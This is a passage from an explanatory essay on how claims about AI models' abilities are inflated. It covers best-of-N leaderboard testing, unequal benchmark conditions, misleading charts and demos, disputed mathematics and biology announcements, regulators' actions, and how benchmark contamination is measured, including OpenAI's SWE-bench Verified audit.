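LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, that this policy has been public since March 2024, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also says that the scores of the two identical entries differ by no more than chance would explain. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing the higher score. LMArena's first reply disappointed Willison for a similar reason. It stressed that the site publishes scores only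 for released models, but ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and release the one that scores highest.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. The paper's simulations are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much the researchers chose to make the simulated versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports this estimate. Between evenly matched models, 3,000 votes leave a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally able versions should score about 14 points too high.

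Fourteen extra points give a model about two more wins in every hundred contests, which few users would notice. But where scores are close together, they can lift it several places in the ranking, and the developer can advertise its rank instead of its score. LMArena promised that when a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. By the reasoning above, if the old score rests on 2,000 votes, the fresh votes halve the boost from luck.

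Real improvement on the leaderboard can also mislead. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts resembling the ones visitors type on the site. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no such data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mixture, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena objects that the result is weak evidence about the live site, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and a language model does the judging. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving much at anything else, which widens the transfer gap described in the first section.

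### Unequal conditions and flattering comparisons

A comparison between two models also depends on how each was tested. When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, its chart showed the model scoring 90.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's answer to each question combined 32 attempts, while GPT-4 answered once after seeing five worked examples. Google's technical report, unlike the chart, also compared the models under equal conditions. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both had 32 attempts, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both answered once after five examples.

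Outsiders sometimes can't reproduce a developer's figure for the same reason. Reiter (2025), a researcher who writes about evaluation, describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's model o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accepts that OpenAI's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified, but thinks they make comparison with other models meaningless. The developer's figure may even be the better guide to capability, since its engineers know how to equip their own model. It is a poor guide to what a customer with ordinary software will get. (Developers can also raise a score by choosing the prompt, or without intending to, through test questions in the training data.)

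A well-known claim about GPT-4 depended heavily on which test takers the model was compared with. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced the percentile to figures for people who sat the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing the previous July, so they scored lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups.

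| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | – |
| July candidates | about 68 | about 48 |
| First-time candidates | about 62 | about 42 |
| Candidates who passed | about 48 | about 15 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded, so the score of 298 may itself be too high. If it is right, GPT-4 did pass, since 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. The percentile exaggerated how well GPT-4 compared with practising lawyers, particularly in writing. The bottom row would have been the most useful to a law firm deciding what to delegate, though it still describes performance on an exam rather than on a client's case.

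The way a developer draws a chart can make a difference look larger without changing any number. If two models score 80% and 84% and the vertical axis starts at 78%, the second bar is three times as tall as the first. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 included a chart in which a bar labelled 52.8 stood taller than one labelled 69.1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup". Critics of exaggeration also choose how to present differences. In their summary, Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of up to 112%, which is correct as a relative gain but sounds much larger than 26 percentage points.

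### Demonstrations

People watching a demonstration seldom know how many failed attempts came before the one they see, and sometimes they can't tell that the answer they're shown is wrong.

At the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pasted part of the US tax code into the model and asked it to work out a married couple's taxes. GPT-4 produced a neat explanation and a figure. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme recognised the example from a set of tax problems they had published for testing computers. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), they report that the figure was wrong and that GPT-4 could not calculate taxes reliably. Almost nobody watching could have noticed the error, because the explanation looked like the work of someone who knew tax law, and people who read a model's explanation are not good at telling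 right answers from wrong ones, as the experiments in the previous section showed.

Google's video for the Gemini launch showed the model apparently talking with a person in real time about drawings and objects on a table. In one scene, the person silently made hand gestures and the model said they were playing rock, paper, scissors. According to Google's account of the prompts, the model had received still pictures of the three gestures, a written question and a hint that it was a game. Google said in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and it confirmed to Bloomberg that it had used still frames and text prompts. The model did recognise the game, but a viewer would have credited it with following live video and working out unprompted what was going on, which are harder tasks.

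### Two announcements about mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Weil deleted the post and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the mistake.

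Finding a forgotten paper that answers a question is a useful ability that mathematicians might have welcomed, but the post described something else. Someone who believed the post would have expected GPT-5 to write original proofs of problems that had defeated specialists, and would have badly overestimated it.

A year later OpenAI made a much larger claim and supported it much better. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it would also release summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the problems attempted, and proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

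OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors to find. The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722, but that figure reflects only what was found within a day.

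None of the three had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The post explains that a reader must still compare the statement in the code with the theorem in the paper, because Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it is given. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary, though an impressive one. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so a journalist who wrote that a computer had checked all 290 would be adding the exaggeration.

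Checking can also require a powerful computer. The Xena post reports that its writer ran out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent access to a machine with 96 processor cores. OpenAI made an earlier set of ten results, released in August 2026, easier to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the release includes a file listing the main results with their exact Lean statements, so a reader has twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages.

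The August release also didn't say how many other problems OpenAI had tried without success, as Willison (2026) remarked. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but if it had spent the same amount on each failure and the model had solved one problem in ten, each solution would really have cost about $20,000. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had set the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 9% of them led to a published result, and some of those results were partial. That rate is extraordinary for open research problems, but a mathematician with a single open problem in mind should still expect the model to fail on it, which nobody could tell from a list of 372 successes.

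### The dispute over an enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude models had found a previously unknown group of enzymes "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a pattern in bacterial DNA that researchers later used to develop a gene-editing method. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a system with a similar layout in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's function was still unknown.

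Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had already made essentially the same discovery but not yet published it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had been studying the enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude while using it. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them, according to a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's staff guided the search to a greater extent than the announcement suggests, according to Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like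 discovery is sparking controversy*.

The dispute is about who found the enzymes first and how much Claude did alone, but only the second question affects an estimate of what Claude can do. If Claude reached the result with little help and without the Copenhagen team's work, it repeated in a day or so a finding that had occupied specialists for years. If Anthropic's scientists steered it towards these enzymes, the result is much weaker evidence of Claude's ability. "High-level direction" could mean anything from a general instruction to search for unusual repeats to a list of promising enzyme families. The full instructions and a record of the scientists' interventions would show which it was. Without them, the announcement is evidence of what Claude and a team of biologists achieved together, not of what Claude would achieve if a laboratory gave it a database and left it to work alone.

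### What regulators have done

Regulators have mostly pursued companies that made claims about their products that they couldn't support. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, announced several AI cases in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. A final order in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop comparing its chatbot to a human lawyer without evidence.

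Workado sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, because the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order forbidding Workado to advertise accuracy figures without reliable evidence. The bookkeeper in the first section had the same kind of problem, with a good score on one kind of material and poor results on another.

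The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, took similar action in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. They paid $400,000 between them to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

The FTC has also reversed itself once, in December 2025, when it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed but invented customer reviews. The Trump administration had told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned what customers could do with the tool rather than an exaggerated accuracy figure, and the FTC issued its order against Workado under the same administration, so the reversal doesn't suggest that companies may now exaggerate accuracy in their advertising.

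This kind of enforcement is harder to apply to the practices described above. Workado had no adequate evidence for its 98%, but a developer that publishes the best of 27 scores did measure that score. American law does treat a misleading omission as deceptive, but the FTC would have to argue that customers relied on the score and that knowing about the other 26 would have mattered to them. That would be difficult for a score inflated by a dozen points on Chatbot Arena. The bar-exam percentile would be easier to challenge, because it drops by 20 points or more with a different comparison group.

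### How far disclosure and later success excuse a claim

Developers also publish their models' weaknesses. In the report that gave GPT-4's bar-exam percentile, OpenAI warned that the model was not fully reliable and could invent facts. In its notes to the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI cautioned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the day the article appeared. When OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, it disclosed that people had picked some of the answers as the best of a few attempts, and that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

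Some of these disclosures help much more than others. A warning that a model makes mistakes doesn't help a lawyer work out whether to read "90th percentile" as 68th or 48th. Readers can calculate a success rate if they know how many problems the model attempted, and customers can expect worse from a single answer if they know that people chose the best of several. A disclosure also has to appear next to the claim, because readers can otherwise miss it, as even Willison did when Meta called its leaderboard entry experimental.

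The other defence is that some bold claims have come true. In May 2026, seven months after Weil deleted the post about Erdős problems, an OpenAI model solved one that Erdős had posed in 1946, on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a newer model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are deeply worried by calls to rush all of mathematics into computer-checkable form, but agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

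Language models produced original proofs within a year of the Erdős episode, so anyone who had concluded from it that they never would was wrong, and by a wider margin than the people who had believed Weil. But Weil's post was about GPT-5, and the later proofs came from other models. A mathematician who subscribed in October 2025 because of the post got a model that was good at finding old papers.

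## How test material in the training data raises benchmark scores

A benchmark score may be too high even if the developer tested a single version of the model, published its only score and fully described the test conditions. If some of the questions were in the training data, the benchmark partly measures memorization, and the model will have a lower success rate on a user's new questions.

### Two kinds of contamination

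Test-set contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's own questions or answers, and task contamination occurs when it includes other worked examples of the same task. Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can identify positive film reviews. If the training data included the benchmark with its answers, the model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of classifying the review. Training on thousands of other labelled reviews wouldn't supply those answers, but it would train the model on the task, so the model's success wouldn't show that it could do an unfamiliar task from instructions alone.

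Practice at labelling reviews makes a model better at that task, which is useful to users in a way that remembering the answer to a test question is not. Task contamination therefore does no harm to someone who wants reviews labelled. But it misleads people who see the model label reviews without any examples in the prompt and expect it to do equally well at a task that hardly anyone has written about.

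*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes the usual ways test material gets into training data. Developers gather training text by copying much of the public web, including sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and researchers post benchmark files. The same questions also appear in blog posts, teaching materials, written-out solutions and translations, so deleting the original file doesn't remove them. Fine-tuning, the later training on sample answers, can bring in both kinds of contamination, because collections of sample questions often resemble benchmarks. Some people also add test items deliberately to raise a score.

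Testing a model can also leak the test. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, suspect that this happened with FOMC, a financial dataset. Its creators tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, and OpenAI may have trained later versions on the creators' inputs. Marking test files doesn't reliably prevent leaks. The creators of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, put a marker in every file so that developers could recognise the files and exclude them, but BIG-Bench still got into GPT-4's training data, as Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*.

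Li and Flanigan tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023 on 16 classification tasks, in which a model chooses a label for a piece of text. They compared each result with the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common label. Models beat the baseline far more often on datasets older than their training data than on newer ones. When the dataset was newer and the researchers couldn't get the model to produce examples of the task, only one of 51 combinations of model and dataset scored significantly better than the baseline.

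The choice of the 51 combinations partly explains this result, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models could do almost nothing new. A capable model can invent an example of a labelling task that wasn't in its training data, so leaving out models that produced examples also leaves out capable models. All five combinations that Li and Flanigan dropped because the model produced examples involved the three latest OpenAI models, which account for only seven of the 51 that remained. The open models in the study scored close to the baseline even on old datasets.

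Li and Flanigan could read the fine-tuning data for two small models. One of them, Alpaca, had eight examples in its data of judging whether a text was positive or negative, and it scored 14.6 points higher on that task than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples, so a gain on one task is weak evidence that examples in the data caused it. The study was a fair warning about the models of 2023, but it doesn't apply to models that prove new theorems, because they couldn't have memorized proofs that didn't exist yet.

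### What remembered questions add to a score

Suppose that a model has met a share c of a benchmark's items in training. If it gets a fraction p of the unseen items right and a fraction m of the seen ones, then

score = (1 − c)p + cm.

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, and the model answers 95% of those correctly and 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67. It would score 0.60 on a clean test, so the inflation is 7 percentage points.

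If a fraction c of a benchmark's items leaked into the training data, and the model gets a fraction m of those items right when it would otherwise have got a fraction p right, the leak inflates its score by c(m − p). A stronger model therefore gains less from the same leak, because it would have got most of the leaked items right anyway. With c = 0.2 and m = 0.95, the inflation is 7 percentage points if p is 0.6 and 1 point if p is 0.9.

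The formula assumes that the seen items are no easier than the others, which is often false. Easy questions tend to be short and conventional, so they probably recur more often online, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. Suppose 20% of the items leaked, and without the leak the model would have solved 80% of those and 55% of the rest. Its score would have been 60%, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.60. If the leak raises its accuracy on the leaked items to 95%, its score rises to 63%, an inflation of 3 points. The formula gives 8 points, because it attributes the whole gap between 95% and 55% to the leak. The paper proposes estimating each item's difficulty from models that can't have seen it, then comparing seen and unseen items of equal difficulty.

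The formula also assumes that seeing some items doesn't help with the others. If it does, p rises too, and comparing seen with unseen items underestimates the inflation.

### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test items. A common rule, dating from GPT-3, counts any shared run of 13 words as a match. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports such a search of samples of up to a million documents from each of four text collections. For nine of 12 benchmarks, the share of items that matched was under 0.3% in every sample. Even if a model went from getting all those items wrong to getting them all right, its score would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points. A full collection may contain more matches than a sample, but the figures suggest that word-for-word copies explain little of the score on many benchmarks.

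This method misses paraphrased and translated copies. It also needs the training data, which most developers keep secret, but outsiders can search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar searched for 513 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and found 13.8% of them online with the correct answer and much of the original wording. That doesn't show that any particular model trained on those pages. They also estimate how many points the leak adds by multiplying accuracy by the share of leaked questions and by 0.4, so the result is an assumption rather than a measurement.

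A memory probe checks a model's answers for traces of the test. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either one word of a question or one of its wrong answer options, and asked six models to fill in what was missing. By their criteria, an average of 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. Much of that probably reflects knowledge of the subject, because a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The exact wording of a wrong option is harder to guess, and the models reproduced it in 14.2% of cases.

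Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, look for contamination in changes to a model's confidence. When a prompt includes a few examples from a dataset, a model usually becomes more confident about further examples from it. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra examples may disrupt its recall and make it less confident. Tests for contamination can also miss it. For example, Li and Flanigan couldn't get Alpaca to reproduce examples of two tasks, even though its fine-tuning data contained them.

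If a benchmark adds questions every year, researchers can compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Roberts and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose cutoff was September 2021, using programming problems from the competition website Codeforces and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. The programmer Horace He had already reported that, among the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones.

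Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub. GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions if they dated from before its training cutoff. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of success on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds on Project Euler. For a problem with a 50% chance of success, that corresponds to a new chance of 51% on Codeforces and 60% on Project Euler. The number of mentions made no difference for Codeforces problems from after the cutoff. GPT-4 solved none of the later Project Euler problems, so the same comparison was impossible.

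The contrast on Codeforces is good evidence that GPT-4 had seen many of the older problems. If popular problems were just easier, GPT-4 should also have done better on the often-mentioned problems from after the cutoff. But GPT-4 also did worse on problems that people find harder, both before and after the cutoff, so it wasn't only remembering.

A date split can miss contamination when the test questions reword the training material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers that appeared after their training cutoffs, and on average scored 2.2 points higher. The team also made fill-in-the-blank questions directly from abstracts. The models tested on these scored 4 to 5 points lower on the later papers in one set and 1 to 2 points lower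 in another. The team then had a model reword the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on problems published after their cutoffs. After the rewording, which left the solutions unchanged, the drop was no longer clear.

Zhang and colleagues think that models recognise text they have seen but not reworded versions of it. They tested this on 40 papers from OLMo 2's public training data, using a technique that ranks training documents by their influence on an answer. The technique ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and 17.5% of the reworded ones. All 40 papers were in the training data, so the absence of a drop in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove that a test's material was absent from the training data.

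The fourth method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. GSM8K is a popular set of primary-school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. They checked that the new problems were no harder. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

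The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems, and models in the Phi and Mistral families consistently scored lower. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further (a correlation of 0.6), so memorization probably caused part of the drop. But the scores of the leading models of 2024, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, hardly dropped. Even the models that dropped most could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them.

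MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to exclude contaminated questions, produced a much larger drop. According to Pan (2026), GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88% on MMLU. Memory of individual questions is unlikely to explain all of that drop. If GPT-4o got 73.4% of unseen questions right and every seen question right, it must have seen 55% of MMLU to score 88%. If it had seen only the 13.8% that Reddy M and Karmakar found online, it would have scored 77%. Harder questions in MMLU-CF may explain some of the remaining gap, a possibility that the checks on GSM1k largely ruled out for arithmetic.

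### Copies in other words

A new test written to match a benchmark can also fail to reveal that a model was trained on some of the benchmark's questions. If that training helps with new questions of the same type, the model will do well on both tests, and its two scores will be similar.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), using Olmo 3, another model with public training data. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its other training data for "semantic duplicates", training items that, in different words, pose the same problem as a test item or supply the idea that solves it. They used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test item, then used Google's Gemini models to classify whether those passages were duplicates.

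The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. The researchers also tested published filters, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Olmo's developers, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. In one set of fine-tuning data, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

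Many of the duplicates are code that people would normally see while learning to program. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain another function that does this. A model that learned from that function gained something useful. But because of such duplicates, MBPP can't show whether a model can write a program unlike any it has seen.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's items and then testing it on both halves. MuSR, in the table, is a benchmark of reasoning puzzles written as stories. Where the table gives a range, it covers several ways of rewording the items.

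| Planted material | Score before (%) | Planted half, after (%) | Other half, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR, reworded copies | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded copies | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

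Olmo 3 improved as much on the half of the MuSR benchmark it hadn't seen in training as on the half it had. Comparing seen with unseen items would therefore have revealed no contamination, even though the score had risen by more than 20 points. Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains "shallow generalization" if they don't extend to related benchmarks.

The evidence on whether the gains are shallow is mixed. Scores on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat after the training on MuSR, but Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it, when guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. After training on reworded MBPP exercises, Olmo 3 rose from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, which looks like ordinary learning. Training on reworded logic puzzles hardly helped, and one way of rewording them lowered the score.

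A second experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. The search had suggested that about four in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP exercise, so the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than the same models trained without the copies. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 was that the model trained without copies got worse. The rate is realistic only for material as common as basic Python exercises, since the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

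Spiesberger and colleagues warn that readers could mistake their results for a debunking of language models. They think progress on benchmarks is partly shallow but real.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the unrepaired code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from the older SWE-bench and filtered out the faulty ones. Developers then quoted its scores when they launched new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company has stopped quoting them.

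OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a tool for building websites. Its hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't specify, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2.

The company then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. The company gave GPT-5 each problem's identifier, description, original repair and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only have learned from training, and it could change its approach after each turn. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't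 given the details away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

All three models reproduced original material. Given a fragment of a bug report, GPT-5.2 named the class and method the programmer had changed and gave the exact condition the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a different fix and quoted four lines of code the fix had removed, along with the comment above them. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers.

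These examples show that the models had seen those problems in training, but not how much this raised any model's score, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce. The company says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but gives no figure for the difference. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a result consistent with this. Models given only the bug report name the faulty file in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, and in up to 53% on other projects. Some of that difference may be because the reports in SWE-bench Verified are more explicit.

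OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name missing from the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one original repair fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

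The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

The faults lower scores, and the contamination raises them. A model that writes a correct repair but gives a function the wrong name fails, while a model that has memorized the name passes and gains an advantage over equally capable models. If GPT-5.2 solved its 31 nearly impossible problems only from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. That is slightly more than the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months, when it went up 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. That is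 plausible for gains of this size, even though the company hasn't measured the total effect of contamination.

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro scores instead (the audit of that benchmark is covered in the section on underrated models). Under the same questioning, models showed fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and none reproduced a complete repair word for word.

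### How much contamination matters

Contamination doesn't always have a lasting effect. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that scores rise with the number of copies of a benchmark in the training data and with the size of the model. But it also cites a 2025 study by Bordt and colleagues that found little or no effect in "overtrained" models, which are trained on much more text than the most efficient amount for their size. Developers commonly overtrain leading models.

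One possible explanation is that a few copies make up a tiny share of a very large training set, and that a model loses much of what it learned from them as training continues. If so, copies in the fine-tuning data should have a larger effect than copies in the first stage of training, because less training follows. The large effects that Spiesberger and colleagues found came from copies in fine-tuning data.

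Models can also keep their correct order when their scores are inflated. If all models have seen the same share c of the items and get the same fraction m of those right, a model with a higher success rate on unseen items still gets a higher score, but the differences between scores are multiplied by 1 − c. With c = 0.2 and m = 0.95, two models that get 60% and 70% of unseen items right score 67% and 75%, so a 10-point lead becomes 8 points. The order can change if one model has seen more of the test than another. For example, a contaminated model that gets 60% of unseen items right but scores 67% ranks above an uncontaminated model that scores 65%.

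*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites two studies to support the view that contamination can inflate scores without changing the rankings. But Reddy M and Karmakar report that MMLU-CF ranked models differently from MMLU. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which larger models gained more from a leak than smaller ones, which would exaggerate the larger models' lead.

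A buyer choosing the better of two models can therefore often trust an old benchmark if their scores are far apart. The benchmark is less useful to a manager deciding whether to let a model work without supervision, because that decision depends on the model's actual success rate.

Contamination can also mislead researchers who compare training methods. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it had led to unreliable results in research on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Models performed differently on MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, than on freshly generated calculations. The team recommends using uncontaminated tests and trying a method on several families of models before drawing conclusions.

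### Held-out and constantly renewed tests

A held-out test avoids the problem by using items that its makers have kept private or written after the training cutoff. The second option is becoming harder. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its current models, so a benchmark with dated tasks has only a few months' worth that are new to them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and some other developers state no cutoff in the documents the review examined. A single cutoff date can also be misleading. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on text up to September 2025 in its first stage, but on data up to May 2026 in later stages.

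Some benchmarks therefore replace their test material with newer material. Uncheatable Eval regularly collects newly published news, fiction, research papers and computer code, and measures how well a model predicts the text. It expresses the result as a compression rate, because the higher the probability a model gives to each token that comes next, the fewer bits it would need to store the text. Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on text from July 2026, and the best model in their main results, Google's Gemma-4-31B, could in theory have compressed the text to 6% of its original size.

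They then compared the results with the same models' scores on MMLU, which has been public for years. Models that compressed new technical text better had higher MMLU scores, with a rank correlation of −0.884 (negative because a lower compression rate is better). The correlation would be much weaker if contamination had greatly changed the order of models on MMLU. But the models ranged from about half a billion to 36 billion weights, and almost any test will rank models of such different sizes similarly. The comparison doesn't show whether MMLU can distinguish between two models of similar ability, or whether its scores are too high.

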